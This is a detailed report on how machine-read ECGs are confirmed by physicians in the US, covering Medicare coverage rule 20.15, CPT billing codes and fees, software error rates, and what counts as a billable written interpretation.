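# Rules that require a physician to confirm machine-read ECGs: billing, accreditation and documentation

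## How a machine-read ECG becomes a signed report

An electrocardiogram (ECG, often EKG in the US) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A routine ECG lasts about ten seconds and shows the heart from 12 views, called leads. Doctors use it to look for heart attacks, abnormal rhythms and faults in how electrical impulses travel through the heart. Most ECG machines now contain software that measures the recorded waveform, called the tracing, and prints diagnostic statements beside it within seconds. These measurements and statements together are the machine reading.

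In American hospitals, a machine-read ECG is provisional until a physician looks at the tracing, accepts or edits the software's reading, and signs. The physician's look at the tracing is called the over-read, and the recorded acceptance or edit is called confirmation. Until confirmation, the printout is an unconfirmed report. Medicare, hospital accreditors, and the makers and regulators of ECG machines all have a role in this process. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, pays physicians for reading ECGs. Whether the rules still ensure that a physician really reviews the tracing, or mainly that one signs the report, depends a good deal on the steps between recording the ECG and billing for it.

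### From the electrodes to the bill

Suppose a woman arrives at an American emergency department with chest pain. A nurse or technician attaches the electrodes, enters her details or scans her wristband, and records the ECG. The hospital can charge for making the recording, the technical component of the test, without waiting for a physician. Northern Light Health's *ECG Management* (2025), instructions for cardiologists at a hospital system in Maine, describes how recording the ECG and transferring it into the electronic record creates this charge, called the facility fee.

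The treating clinician, usually an emergency physician, reads the ECG next, with the machine's statements printed at the top of the page. The American Heart Association recommends that a physician interpret the ECG of every adult with chest pain within 10 minutes, a standard that Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues (2023) took as their starting point in *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG in Emergency Department Triage*. The physician looks for the pattern of a heart attack that needs immediate treatment to reopen a blocked artery, then calls in the catheterisation team, orders blood tests, or lets the patient wait.

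Meanwhile the tracing waits in a queue for a cardiologist to read it. At the Children's Hospital at Montefiore in New York, which switched to a digital system in June 2012, wireless ECG carts send each recording to a central server, where a cardiologist can open it from any computer with access. According to the Maine instructions, the cardiologist's screen shows the patient's medications, past procedures and earlier ECGs, and has electronic calipers for measuring intervals by hand. The cardiologist types or dictates the final reading and marks the result as normal or not, which determines the folder where the ordering clinician receives it. Choosing "None" sends the result to the folder for normal results. For long lists, a "Batch Accelerator" loads one ECG after another until the worklist is empty.

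The physician finishes by clicking "Sign & Close", which completes the medical record and starts the bill. The report's status in the chart changes to "Auth-Verified", and the professional fee, the charge for interpreting the test, "drops automatically". Both happen regardless of how long the physician spent on the tracing.

The over-read and the bill can come long after the patient has gone home. *Improving ECG Services at a Children's Hospital* (Osei, Gates and colleagues, 2015) reports on the first six months of the Montefiore system. The median time from recording to official reading was 17 hours, with a range of about two minutes to 131 hours. Some of the longest delays may have occurred because carts failed to transmit. Billing took an average of 12 days, down from 21 under the old paper system. The hospital that tested a sorting program in *Automatic triage of twelve-lead electrocardiograms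 using deep convolutional neural networks* (2023) requires a cardiologist or cardiology resident to over-read every ECG from other departments within 24 hours, or sooner if a colleague asks.

In some places, the person who reads an ECG does not have to be a physician. NICE's *Remote ECG interpretation consultancy services for cardiovascular disease*, a briefing from the body that advises the health service in England, lists a commercial service in which an accredited cardiac physiologist writes the report and consultant cardiologists check quality. That service takes two hours on average. Another takes between 4 and 48 hours and may supply a technician's report.

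### How the software reads a tracing

A program first converts the voltage at the skin into a series of numbers, commonly 500 a second for each lead. It then looks for heartbeats, each of which produces a small P wave as the upper chambers activate, a tall, steep QRS complex as the lower chambers activate, and a slower T wave as the lower chambers recover. In a simple version, the program subtracts each number from the next and marks a QRS complex where the difference passes a set threshold, which means the voltage is changing fast. It searches before and after the QRS complex for the P and T waves, then measures heights, widths and the intervals between waves. An IBM program of the late 1960s extracted 288 such measurements from the 12 leads, according to Jenkins (1983), in *Automated Electrocardiography and Arrhythmia Monitoring*.

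The second stage turns measurements into diagnoses. *Accuracy and reliability of using computerized interpretation of electrocardiograms for routine examinations* (Corabian, 2002), a technology assessment for the Canadian province of Alberta, described three approaches. The most common applies rules written by experts. For example, if the QRS complex in a chest lead exceeds a certain height, the program prints "left ventricular hypertrophy" (a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber). Statistical programs calculate the probability of each diagnosis from the measurements and how common the condition is among the patients tested. Neural networks learn the link between tracing and diagnosis from large numbers of labelled examples. Hospitals have begun to try this kind of model on live patients, as in the alternating-day trial in *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation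 System in the Emergency Department* (2026).

Rhythm is the hard part of an ECG for a program to interpret. P waves are small and slow, so they are easily lost in electrical noise, and in an abnormal rhythm they are often hidden by a QRS complex or T wave. A program that misses them will usually get the rhythm wrong, and Jenkins traced most failures of automated rhythm diagnosis to missed P waves.

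### Why physicians were asked to check

Hubert Pipberger, a cardiologist at the Veterans Administration hospital in Washington, began the work in 1957 with a program that found and measured the waves but offered no diagnosis. Cesar Caceres, at a federal laboratory in the same city, started a rival program in 1959; his first version needed 64 minutes of computer time for a single lead. A version of the Caceres program became public in October 1969, and companies and universities adapted it. Hospitals without a computer could send tracings by telephone to a central one. Telemed, a commercial service of this kind, returned a report within five minutes and offered a physician's over-read as an option. By Jenkins's figures, computers processed about 200,000 ECGs in the United States in 1970 and more than 7 million in 1978. Microprocessors then allowed the bedside machine to do the analysis, and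 most ECG machines sold today can print an interpretation, according to *Automated ECG Interpretation* (2021), a history co-written by Peter Macfarlane, who worked on one of the first hospital systems, in Glasgow.

The federal government helped fund these early services through the Regional Medical Programs, grants meant to spread specialist care beyond the big medical centres. In August 1971 a subcommittee of the programme's advisory council reported on five regions that had tried computer reading. *Computer Assisted EKG Analysis and the Regional Medical Programs* (Gimbel, Dunning and Farrell, 1971) gave an unfavourable assessment. Programs wrongly called between 2% and 20% of ECGs abnormal, missed 3% to 5% of abnormal ones, and disagreed with physicians on roughly one tracing in five. Since a trained physician checked the output anyway, the computer's reading saved no physician time. A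 conventional ECG cost about $15. A computerised one might cost $2.50, but only if a system handled about 100,000 tracings a year and became accurate enough to do without the physician. Missouri's service was recording 12,000 a year. In Florida, one of ten participating hospitals had agreed to pay for the service.

The scheme's staff consulted outside experts on the report and produced a fuller, more favorable draft the following January. That draft, Regional Medical Programs Service (1972), put agreement between computer and physician at about 85% overall, with 90% for the shape of the waves and 75–80% for rhythm. The staff concluded that the remaining disagreements were serious enough to require "human validation of all computer analyzed EKGs". They made an exception for screening healthy populations, where a tracing that the computer called normal seemed to need no further check. They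 considered a computer reading medically and legally unacceptable unless a skilled reader verified it, and recommended that any system receiving the scheme's help include this verification. They noted that most commercial vendors left the physician's check out of the service they sold.

The draft also contains most of the later argument about fees. If a hospital simply added the cost of the computer to the physician's customary charge, the ECG would become more expensive. The staff thought the computer might halve the time a cardiologist needed for a batch of mostly abnormal tracings, although a finding five months earlier was that it saved none, so they suggested that physicians' fees might have to come down. They also did not expect cardiologists to examine every tracing equally closely. An ECG that the computer had called normal needed "no more than casual verification", which would leave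 more time for the difficult ones. With batch processing, a verified report took twelve hours or less. The wait for a signature has not shortened much since then; four decades later, the median in New York was 17 hours.

### How often the software is wrong

The best-known modern accuracy figure, now dated, comes from Shah and Rubin (2007), *Errors in the computerized electrocardiogram interpretation of cardiac rhythm*, which compared the software's reading of the rhythm with that of two expert readers in 2,112 randomly selected ECGs. The software was right in 88.0% of them. It was right in 95.0% of ECGs showing sinus rhythm, the normal rhythm, but in only 53.5% (192 of 359) of those showing any other rhythm. The overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of patients. If half had abnormal rhythms and the two rates held, the software would be right about three-quarters of the time.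 More than half of the ECGs whose rhythm the software got wrong also contained another major error.

*The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025) examined a current device's readings of ECGs from 526 adults in Poland who had reported cardiovascular complaints. Trained medical students read the tracings, and two cardiologists who had not seen the machine's output verified their readings. About 39% of the automatic readings contained an error, rising to 46% in people aged 60 or over. Of the 193 faulty readings that the researchers sorted by type, 112 missed a finding and 111 reported one that was not there, so at least 30 did both. In one case the machine reported sinus rhythm with a conduction block in a 70-year-old woman who had atrial fibrillation, a disorganised rhythm that can cause strokes.

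This does not show that software has got worse since 2007, because Kraik and colleagues counted errors of every kind, while Shah and Rubin's headline figure covered only rhythm. Kraik and colleagues also tested one manufacturer's device on a modest number of patients. Their counts differ slightly between text and tables, and their ethics approval dates from 2017, so some of the tracings may be several years old. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) found that physicians step in somewhat less often in routine practice, altering 31.3% of machine readings at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, between 2011 and 2023. An error rate anywhere in this range is still a good reason to have someone check the readings. The danger is greatest when the clinician who ordered the ECG reads tracings poorly and trusts the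 printed diagnosis, which can lead to needless tests or harmful treatment. This is the main argument for expert over-reading in *Computer Interpreted Electrocardiograms* (2017).

Physicians' readings are an imperfect standard, though. In 1972 the federal staff estimated that skilled readers reproduced a diagnosis only about 80% of the time. Jenkins described a 1975 test on 1,192 patients whose diagnoses rested on evidence other than the ECG. Pipberger's statistical program classified 86% of them correctly, against 68% for a conventional reading of the standard 12 leads. The European studies recounted in Macfarlane's history found that rule-based programs agreed better with cardiologists, while probabilistic programs agreed better with the patients' actual condition. An over-read brings the report into line with a cardiologist's opinion, which usually helps the patient, but that opinion can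 be wrong.

### Rules about payment, records and labels

Under Medicare's payment rules, recording an ECG and interpreting it have separate billing codes. Medicare pays the interpretation fee only for an "interpretation and report", meaning a reading that a physician has put in writing. If a clinician only looks at the tracing, Medicare counts that as a "review", which is part of the visit. Accreditation and record-keeping rules govern which physicians in a hospital may issue official readings and who must sign what enters the chart. Labelling covers the manufacturer's instructions and the word "unconfirmed" on the printout, which let readers know that no physician has signed it yet.

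A payment rule does not ban clinicians from using an ECG before a physician has confirmed it. A cardiologist who never signs earns no professional fee, but the emergency physician has already treated the patient. At Montefiore, cardiologists officially interpreted 53 ECGs a month before the digital system and 216 afterwards, while admissions and outpatient visits stayed level. Osei and colleagues think the new system mostly captured ECGs that had been missing from the official process, because paper copies were lost or because residents and other clinicians read them on the ward and nobody sent them on. If so, clinicians had been managing children's care without an official reading for about three in every four tracings, and the hospital had lost the fee and the record for them.

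A rule that barred clinicians from using a machine-read ECG until a cardiologist confirmed it would conflict with the ten-minute standard for chest pain. For those patients, the safeguard has to be the treating clinician's own review of the ECG. The cardiologist's signature comes hours later, when it can correct the record or prompt a call to the patient but cannot change the first decision. Hospitals could wait for confirmation of less urgent ECGs, but some are moving towards less over-reading. The model in the automatic triage study sorts incoming tracings by urgency, sends the acute ones for immediate consultation and recommends no over-read for the normal ones. This is similar to the exception that federal staff made for screening in 1972. A hospital can adopt that policy on clinical grounds, but if it bills Medicare, it gives up the interpretation fee for every tracing that no physician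 reads and reports.

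## Medicare's coverage rule and the billing codes

Medicare decides coverage and payment for an ECG separately. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1984 report to Congress, *Medical Technology and the Costs of the Medicare Program*, defines coverage as whether a service counts as a benefit, and payment as how much Medicare pays for it and by what method. Medicare covers computer analysis of an ECG but pays the interpretation fee only for a physician's report.

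### National Coverage Determination 20.15

Medicare's rule on ECGs is national coverage determination 20.15, *Electrocardiographic Services* (2004), issued by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. It has been in force since 26 August 2004 and binds the private contractors that process claims. Medicare covers an ECG when the patient has documented signs or symptoms, or when there is another clinical reason for the test. It does not cover ECGs done for screening or as part of a routine examination, except at the one-time "Welcome to Medicare" visit. Coverage "includes the review and interpretation of EKGs only by a physician".

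The coverage rule lists computer analysis first among covered services, provided it takes place "in a setting and under the circumstances required for coverage of other EKG services". The patient must therefore still have a symptom, a treating clinician must order the test, and a physician must provide any interpretation. Contractors check the symptom requirement against lists of diagnosis codes. In August 2026 the contractor Noridian posted *Billing and Coding* (2026), a notice that added three codes for supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the heart's lower chambers. Contractors refuse claims that have neither a listed diagnosis nor other evidence of need, regardless of who read the tracing.

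The phrase "only by a physician" does not define how the physician must read the ECG. CMS set no minimum reading time and did not specify whether the physician must study the tracing before looking at the machine's statements or may start from the statements and look for reasons to disagree. Outside independent testing companies, CMS limits separate physician payment to the patient's attending or consulting physician, so a cardiologist who reads from a worklist and never meets the patient presumably counts as a consultant. In practice, the requirement is also less strict than the word "physician" suggests, because other parts of Medicare law let nurse practitioners and physician assistants bill for many services that a physician would otherwise perform.

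The same ruling covers heart monitors that patients wear for a day or longer, but CMS expects physicians to do much less direct reading of these recordings. A Holter monitor, the most common kind, typically records for 24 hours. A computer analyses the recording, and "a physician interprets the computer-generated report". With some other monitors, a technician watches the incoming signals and calls a physician only when one falls outside preset limits. Reading every beat would be impractical. The 1985 version of the rule estimated that a 12-hour recording could contain up to 70,000 heartbeats, which would take a physician more than 19 hours to review at one beat a second. A physician can look at every beat on a routine ten-second ECG, but the ruling doesn't require it.

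### How the rule changed between 1985 and 2004

CMS lists one earlier version of the ruling, effective from 1 June 1985 until the 2004 revision. Its wording is in the *Coverage Issues Appendix* (1984), a manual of the Health Care Financing Administration, as CMS was called until 2001. The agency replaced the manual's pages one at a time, so it contains pages from both 1980 and 2003. The page on computer-read ECGs is dated June 1985.

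HCFA accepted computer interpretation as "a valid and effective technique" and allowed payment for it under the same conditions as other ECG services, a phrase that remains in the current rule. When a laboratory submitted a single charge for recording an ECG, running it through a computer and having a physician check the result, it had to name on the claim form the physician who had certified the printout. If the form named nobody, HCFA instructed its carriers, as contractors were then called, to conclude that there was no professional component and pay only for the technical one. If the laboratory sold the computer reading without a physician's check, the patient's own physician could charge for checking it.

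HCFA also told carriers that the physician's fee for checking a computer-read ECG should be "substantially less" than the fee for reading a conventional one, because the computer markedly reduced the demand on the physician's time. The total charge, including recording, should never exceed what was reasonable for an ECG that a physician had read unaided. The federal staff draft of 1972 had raised the same idea. HCFA gave no figure for the discount. Carriers at that time worked out a "reasonable charge" for each service, so two carriers could have interpreted "substantially less" quite differently.

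Under the old manual, separate payment also depended on local custom. An attending or consulting physician could charge for interpreting an ECG only where physicians normally charged for this on top of the office visit. The manual also states that Medicare does not pay for interpretations by anyone other than a physician. That statement is on a page dated October 1995, so it may be newer than the paragraph on computers.

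The 2004 revision removed the instructions on certifying the printout and the lower physician's charge, but kept the computer clause and the physician-only rule. CMS announced the change to physicians in a notice with the same title, *Electrocardiographic Services* (2004), which described it as an updated framework for deciding which heart monitors to cover. The notice gave no reason for dropping the price rule, but the most likely reason is that the rule no longer mattered. Medicare withdrew the separate interpretation fee in 1992 and later restored it, and by 2004 it had long paid physicians from a national fee schedule, so carriers had no local charges to reduce. Still, the revision removed the only passage in the ruling that tied the physician's fee to how much work the computer left for the physician.

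Medicare's practice before June 1985 is harder to establish. The 1972 draft advised a grant programme that had no authority over Medicare payment. HCFA's wording may be older than the date on its page, since it says computer reading "will improve" services and treats the savings as still to come, although the technique was already in wide use by the late 1970s. Without a national rule, each carrier probably made its own decision, because carriers determined which claims were for covered services. Some may have paid the full physician's fee for a computer-read ECG while others paid less.

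### Three codes for one ECG

Three codes from the American Medical Association's CPT list separate the machine's recording from the physician's interpretation on a bill for a routine ECG with at least 12 leads. Code 93000 covers the recording, interpretation and report. Code 93005 covers "tracing only, without interpretation and report", and code 93010 covers only the interpretation and report. The *Reimbursement Guide* from AliveCor, which makes portable ECG recorders, lists Medicare's national average payments for 2026 as $15.36 for 93000, $7.01 for 93005 and $8.35 for 93010, so the payments for the two parts add up to the payment for the whole service.

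For example, a man sees his doctor about palpitations at a practice that owns an ECG machine. The doctor orders an ECG and notes the reason. An assistant attaches the electrodes and records the ECG, and the machine prints "atrial fibrillation" above the waveform. The practice can bill 93005 and collect $7.01. It would collect the same amount if the machine printed no diagnosis, because Medicare does not count the software's statement as an interpretation. The fee schedule assigns zero physician work to 93005.

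The doctor then looks at the printout, agrees with it and starts treatment. This may be the most clinically important moment of the visit, but Medicare considers it a review and pays for it as part of the visit. *ECG interpretation*, from the insurer Priority Health, cites the passage of Medicare's claims manual that makes this distinction for emergency patients. Under that passage, a bill based on a review of the findings, without a complete written report like one a specialist would prepare, does not qualify for separate payment.

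If the doctor does write the report, the practice bills 93000 instead of 93005 and collects $15.36. If a cardiologist elsewhere writes it, the practice keeps its $7.01 and the cardiologist bills 93010 for $8.35. Either way, the physician's report accounts for 54% of the total payment. The physician's share used to be smaller. In 1972 university centres charged around $4.50 to $6.50 for a computer-read ECG that included a physician's check, and according to the Regional Medical Programs Service only a relatively small fraction of that went to the physicians. Those prices understated the cost, because industry, foundations and research budgets supported the centres and junior doctors did some of the checking.

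For hospital inpatients, Medicare pays the hospital a fixed amount per admission, based on the patient's diagnosis and regardless of how many tests the patient has. An extra ECG, with or without a machine reading, normally adds nothing to that payment. Medicare pays separately for the physician's interpretation, so the physician's report is the only step that brings in Medicare money for that tracing.

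Patients with chest pain often have several ECGs in a day. AliveCor advises that payers typically pay for 93000 once per patient per day and want a reason for any repeat, such as a technical failure or a clinical need. The bill for a repeat carries modifier 76 if the same clinician repeated the test, or 77 if a different one did.

### What the reading fee comes to per hour

Medicare calculates a physician's fee by multiplying the service's total relative value units (RVUs) by a conversion factor, which for most physicians is $33.4009 in 2026. This gives $8.35 for code 93010 (0.25 RVUs), $15.36 for 93000 (0.46 RVUs) and $7.01 for 93005 (0.21 RVUs), so AliveCor's figures are consistent with the official factor to the cent. AliveCor refers readers to Medicare's online fee lookup for the amount in their area because payment varies by location.

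Of the 0.25 RVUs, 0.17 are for the physician's work, worth $5.68. The remaining 0.08, or $2.67, covers practice expenses and malpractice insurance. Medicare sets the work value partly from an estimate of how long the service takes. The estimate applies to the code as a whole, and individual readings are not timed.

If a hospital records 100,000 ECGs a year and a physician reports every one at the Medicare rate, the fees come to $835,000. In practice, some patients would not be on Medicare, and other insurers pay different rates, but the total helps show how income depends on speed.

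| Time per reading | Physician hours for 100,000 ECGs | Fee income per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 833 | $1,002 |
| 1 minute | 1,667 | $501 |
| 2 minutes | 3,333 | $251 |
| 5 minutes | 8,333 | $100 |

The annual income is the same in every row. At 30 seconds per ECG, one physician could read the year's ECGs in less than half of a 2,000-hour working year. At five minutes, the hospital would need more than four full-time physicians. If software cuts the average reading from a minute to 30 seconds, the physician's hourly income doubles while Medicare pays the same amount. HCFA's 1985 price rule was meant to prevent this. Under today's codes, the fee for 93010 does not depend on whether the machine offered a diagnosis. The fee may already account for the machine's help, since most machines now print a reading, but there is no separate fee for unaided readings to compare it with.

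The incentive to read quickly is strongest for tracings that the software calls normal. Suppose a cardiologist reads 100 ECGs, 60 of which the machine has labelled normal. If she spends 15 seconds on each of those 60 and two minutes on each of the other 40, she finishes in 95 minutes and earns $527 an hour. Spending a full minute on each normal one would bring the total to 140 minutes and cut her earnings to $358 an hour. Medicare pays the same fee whether or not she finds a missed heart attack in the extra time, and whether she accepts the machine's statement or rewrites it.

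A fast reading is not necessarily careless, because an experienced reader can recognise a normal ECG in seconds. A cardiologist who signs a wrong report also risks a lawsuit and her reputation, and many employed cardiologists earn a salary while the hospital collects the fee. The fee usefully gives the hospital a reason to get every tracing to a physician, as Montefiore came closer to doing when it went digital. But it pays nothing extra for time spent on a difficult tracing, so the care taken with each one depends on the reader's conscience, the hospital's own checks and the fear of being sued.

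The fee is small, but it adds up. Every million readings at the national rate cost $8.35 million, which Medicare and its patients share.

### Codes for newer software

The diagnosis that an ordinary ECG machine prints has no code of its own, but newer kinds of software have Category III codes, a temporary CPT set for emerging technologies. One pair, introduced in 2023, is for software that looks for signs of heart disease that an ordinary reading of the tracing is not designed to find. *CPT Coding for Assistive Algorithmic Electrocardiogram for Cardiac Dysfunction* (2024), a guide from Tempus, which sells such software, describes this as an "assistive" and "risk-based" assessment for problems such as a weak pumping chamber, high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, or hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle. Code 0764T applies when the ECG is recorded at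 the time of the assessment, and 0765T when it was recorded earlier.

The output is an estimate of risk, and a positive result is often wrong. In *How AI is impacting electrocardiography and ECG interpretation*, Tempus describes a model it trained on more than 930,000 ECGs to detect a weakly pumping heart. About two in five of the patients the model flags have the condition when checked with an ultrasound scan. The company tells users to interpret results alongside the original ECG, other tests and the patient's symptoms.

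Code 0764T is an add-on that a provider can bill only with 93000 or 93010, both of which include a physician's interpretation and report. It cannot be billed with 93005, which covers only the tracing, so a provider cannot charge for it if no physician has reported the ECG. Code 0765T does not have to be billed with another service. A hospital can run the software on an archived tracing without anyone reading it again, and the code's text does not require that a physician reported it originally.

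Since January 2025 Medicare has paid hospital outpatient departments $128.90 for either service, separately from anything else done on the same day. Tempus lists no payment for physicians' offices. Medicare sets the rate for a group of services that cost hospitals similar amounts, so it does not measure what the result is worth to a patient. The rate is about 15 times the fee for the physician's reading that 0764T depends on, and Medicare no longer follows HCFA's old principle that a computer should never make an ECG more expensive. That principle concerned software that did the physician's job faster, while the new codes are for findings the physician would not otherwise have had.

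Descriptions of these payments sometimes blur that difference. *CMS sets Medicare payment for AI-enabled ECG analysis* (Shryock, 2025) reported the rate from an announcement by Viz.ai, whose software looks for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, and quoted a company official who welcomed payment for "AI-powered ECG interpretation". But the code text that Tempus reproduces describes risk assessment, and the fee for interpretation still goes to the physician.

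It is uncertain whether Medicare will pay hospitals to run software over large archives of stored ECGs. At $128.90 each, 10,000 old tracings would bring a hospital almost $1.3 million. But Medicare does not cover ECG services for screening, and analyzing stored tracings from patients with no symptoms looks very much like screening. A hospital would need a clinical reason for each patient, and Tempus warns that a billing code does not guarantee payment.

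A second family of codes covers devices that record fewer leads than usual and generate the rest by algorithm. As with the older codes, one covers the whole service (0903T), one the tracing alone (0904T), and one the interpretation and report alone (0905T). Every ECG machine computes some of its leads exactly from others, such as lead III, which is lead II minus lead I. A reduced-lead device also estimates chest leads that no electrode measured. A physician who reads such a tracing is checking the software's diagnosis against a waveform that software partly generated, so if the estimate is wrong, both the diagnosis and the evidence for it may be wrong.

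Medicare has no national physician fee for any of the three codes. Each contractor sets a price or declines to pay, and AliveCor, whose device falls in this group, knows of no date for a national fee. In 2026, hospital outpatient departments can collect $60.59 for 0904T, which covers the tracing without a physician's report. AliveCor argues that 93000 may suit its recordings because it considers the number of electrodes irrelevant as long as a clinician interprets a 12-lead tracing. The company has a financial interest in this argument, because 93000 has a national fee, unlike 0903T.

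The table sets the eight codes side by side, with payments from AliveCor and Tempus.

| Code | Service | Physician's report | Medicare payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93000 | Ordinary 12-lead ECG, whole service | Part of the service | $15.36 (2026) |
| 93005 | Tracing only | Not required | $7.01 (2026) |
| 93010 | Interpretation and report only | The service itself | $8.35 (2026) |
| 0764T | Risk assessment, new ECG | Required, through 93000 or 93010 | $128.90, hospital outpatient (2025) |
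| 0765T | Risk assessment, earlier ECG | Not required by the code | $128.90, hospital outpatient (2025) |
| 0903T | Generated 12-lead ECG, whole service | Part of the service | No national physician fee |
| 0904T | Generated ECG, tracing only | Not required | $60.59, hospital outpatient (2026) |
| 0905T | Generated ECG, interpretation and report only | The service itself | No national physician fee |

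The word "assistive" in the risk codes matches a category in a scheme that the American Medical Association added to the CPT code book in 2022 to classify medical software by how much of the work it does. Assistive software detects relevant data without analysing them or drawing conclusions. Augmentative software analyses or measures data and gives the physician a clinically meaningful result. With both, a physician still has to interpret the data and write the report. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a physician taking part at the time. The scheme divides autonomous software into three levels by how far it can act before a physician steps in.

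The scheme fits ECGs loosely. A score for the risk of a weak heart seems closer to the augmentative class than to the assistive one. An ECG cart that prints "atrial fibrillation" with no physician in the room does roughly what the scheme calls autonomous interpretation, and such machines were common decades before the scheme existed. The descriptions of codes 93000, 93005 and 93010 name no class, and for billing purposes the printed diagnosis is part of the tracing.

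Medicare does pay for autonomous reading of retinal photographs. Under code 92229, software examines the photographs for disease, most often the damage that diabetes causes, and reports the result without a physician. None of the 12-lead ECG codes covers autonomous reading. To allow it, the American Medical Association would have to write a new code, and CMS would have to revise the words "only by a physician" in its coverage rule.

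## What a written interpretation must contain to be paid

Medicare pays the reading fee only for a physician's report, and CMS gives its contractors a short description of what counts as one. Contractors and private insurers have added their own lists of requirements, and they disagree about whether the most common shortcut, in which the physician signs the machine reading or writes "agree" beside it, is enough.

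### Interpretation or review

CMS's *Medicare Claims Processing Manual Chapter 13* (2025) describes what the written interpretation should contain in a passage on X-rays and ECGs of emergency patients, dated October 2003. The visit fee covers a simple review of the tracing. To earn a separate fee, the report should be like a specialist's and cover the findings, the clinical issues they bear on, and any earlier results available for comparison. CMS counts notes such as "fx-tibia", for an X-ray of a broken shin, and "EKG-normal" as reviews only.

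The manual cites a federal regulation, 42 CFR 415.120(a), reproduced in eCFR's *Conditions for payment*. It allows Medicare to pay for an interpretation only if the physician has prepared a written report for the patient's medical record. The regulation's heading is "Radiology services" and its examples are X-rays, angiograms and ultrasound, but CMS applies the same condition to ECGs. The manual, which instructs contractors but is not a regulation, adds the more detailed requirements on findings, clinical issues and comparisons. The manual's passage concerns emergency patients, but insurers such as Priority Health apply its standard to ECG readings in general.

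The American Medical Association's CPT code book sets its own requirements: a specific order for the ECG, a documented reason for it, and a "separate, signed, written and retrievable report". These have applied in their present form since 1 January 2008, according to *X-Ray*, a set of billing answers from the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP). The report need not be on a separate sheet of paper. AAPC's *Separate but Not Looseleaf* recounts that a Medicare official, Terrence Kay, told ACEP in June 1996 that a complete interpretation could be part of the emergency department's treatment record. Some contractors and auditors insisted on a separate page anyway.

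CPT has no clear standard for what the report must contain, according to ACEP. The college lists the elements physicians usually include, and CMS adds the clinical issues. Most of them are already on the page when the ECG comes out of the machine:

| Element | What it describes | Does the machine print it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | Where each heartbeat starts and whether the beats are regular | Yes |
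| Rate | Beats per minute | Yes |
| Axis | The overall direction of the electrical signal in the lower chambers | Yes |
| Intervals | How long the signal takes to pass through parts of the heart (PR, QRS, QTc) | Yes |
| ST segments, Q waves, T waves | Changes in shape that can point to a blocked artery or an old heart attack | Usually, as diagnostic statements |
| Comparison | What has changed since an earlier ECG | Sometimes |
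| Clinical issues | What the findings mean for this patient's complaint | No |

Contractors have asked for different items from this list. AAPC's *93000 Requires Formal Written Interpretation* quotes the policy of Novitas, the contractor for Pennsylvania, which wanted comments on rhythm, rate, axis, any acute or chronic changes, and the most recent earlier tracing. AAPC's *What Does Separately Identifiable Mean* reports that other contractors accepted any three of seven elements. Kenneth DeHart, the head of a physician group in South Carolina, suggested a minimum of rhythm, rate, and the shape of the QRS complex and ST segment. In Part B Insider's *The Denial Is in the Details for Routine EKGs*, he proposed a "sniff test" of whether the note could pass for one written by a cardiologist.

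A physician who bills for the interpretation cannot also count it toward the work of the visit to help justify a higher visit fee. The distinction between interpretation and review therefore keeps Medicare from paying twice. It also gives insurers a reason to refuse small claims. ED Coding & Reimbursement Alert's *EKG Denials* (2014) reported that payers were again "aggressively bundling" the ECG fee into the emergency visit.

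### Agreeing with the printout

The reimbursement specialist at a 42-physician clinic in Georgia asked HCFA, CMS's predecessor, whether physicians need to write anything when the machine has already printed an interpretation, and learned that a signature on the printout was not enough. When she later asked whether the rule had changed, Internal Medicine Coding Alert's *Clinical Decision-Making Support Necessary* addressed her question. An HCFA official referred the newsletter to the regional carrier, whose policy covered medical necessity and who had ordered the test, but not what the physician had to write.

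The newsletter then asked consultants. Randy Thompson, who audited medical records for clients, would accept a note written on the printout but gave no credit for a signature alone. He argued that a physician who only signs is letting the machine do the interpretation, and the technical fee already covers the machine's work. This is the best argument for requiring more than a signature, because it follows from how Medicare divides the bill. If the technical fee covers the printed diagnosis, the physician has to add something to that diagnosis to earn the professional fee.

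Contractors disagreed about how much a written interpretation must contain. WPS, the contractor for Michigan, let physicians work from the printout, according to Cardiology Coding Alert's *Know What Counts for ECG Interpretation*. The physician had to note agreement or disagreement, correct any errors and sign the note. To correct an error, it was enough to cross out the faulty statement and write in the right one. WPS gave the example of a machine that reports right bundle branch block (RBBB), a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, when a pacemaker is producing every beat. It expected a note such as "Disagree with RBBB. Completely paced rhythm with ventricular rate of 72; agree with rest".

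CIGNA, another company that processed Medicare claims, took the opposite view. It advised that the word "agree" or a signature on a computerized report counted only as a review, according to Cardiology Coding Alert's *Bill Pre-Op EKG Documentation Right*. Palmetto GBA, a third contractor, wanted documentation that was "more than a repetition of a computerized interpretation" and showed the reader's own thinking, according to a policy quoted in AAPC's *Medicare Part B Policy Palmetto GBA MAC*. These statements appear to be more than ten years old, and contractors today may apply different rules. Although all three companies were applying the same federal standard, physicians in different states could write the same word on the same kind of printout and get different payment decisions.

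Private insurers have not settled the matter either. Priority Health, which lists WPS among its references, tells physicians to record whether they agree with the computer's findings, any they dispute, and anything they have added or corrected. It also asks for the usual complete report and an indication that the billing physician personally read the ECG. The report may be a paragraph in the chart or a note on the tracing.

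*ECG Reimbursement*, a policy of the insurer Blue Cross North Carolina, has a longer list and no instruction about agreeing with the computer. The report must include the patient's name, date of birth, age and identification number, the ordering physician's name and the date of the test. It must also include the full 12-lead tracing, all intervals, the axis, the rhythm, the rate, an interpretation by the billing provider, a signature and the date of the interpretation. If the patient's details are entered correctly, an ECG machine can supply nearly everything on this list except the last three items.

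Coding newsletters, which advise billing staff, generally recommend writing more. The Primary Care Coding Alert's *FP's Opinion Counts When Coding ECG's I&R* recommends that family doctors explain why they agree or disagree with the machine. A physician can write "agree" without looking at the tracing, but a reason has to refer to something on it or in the patient's history.

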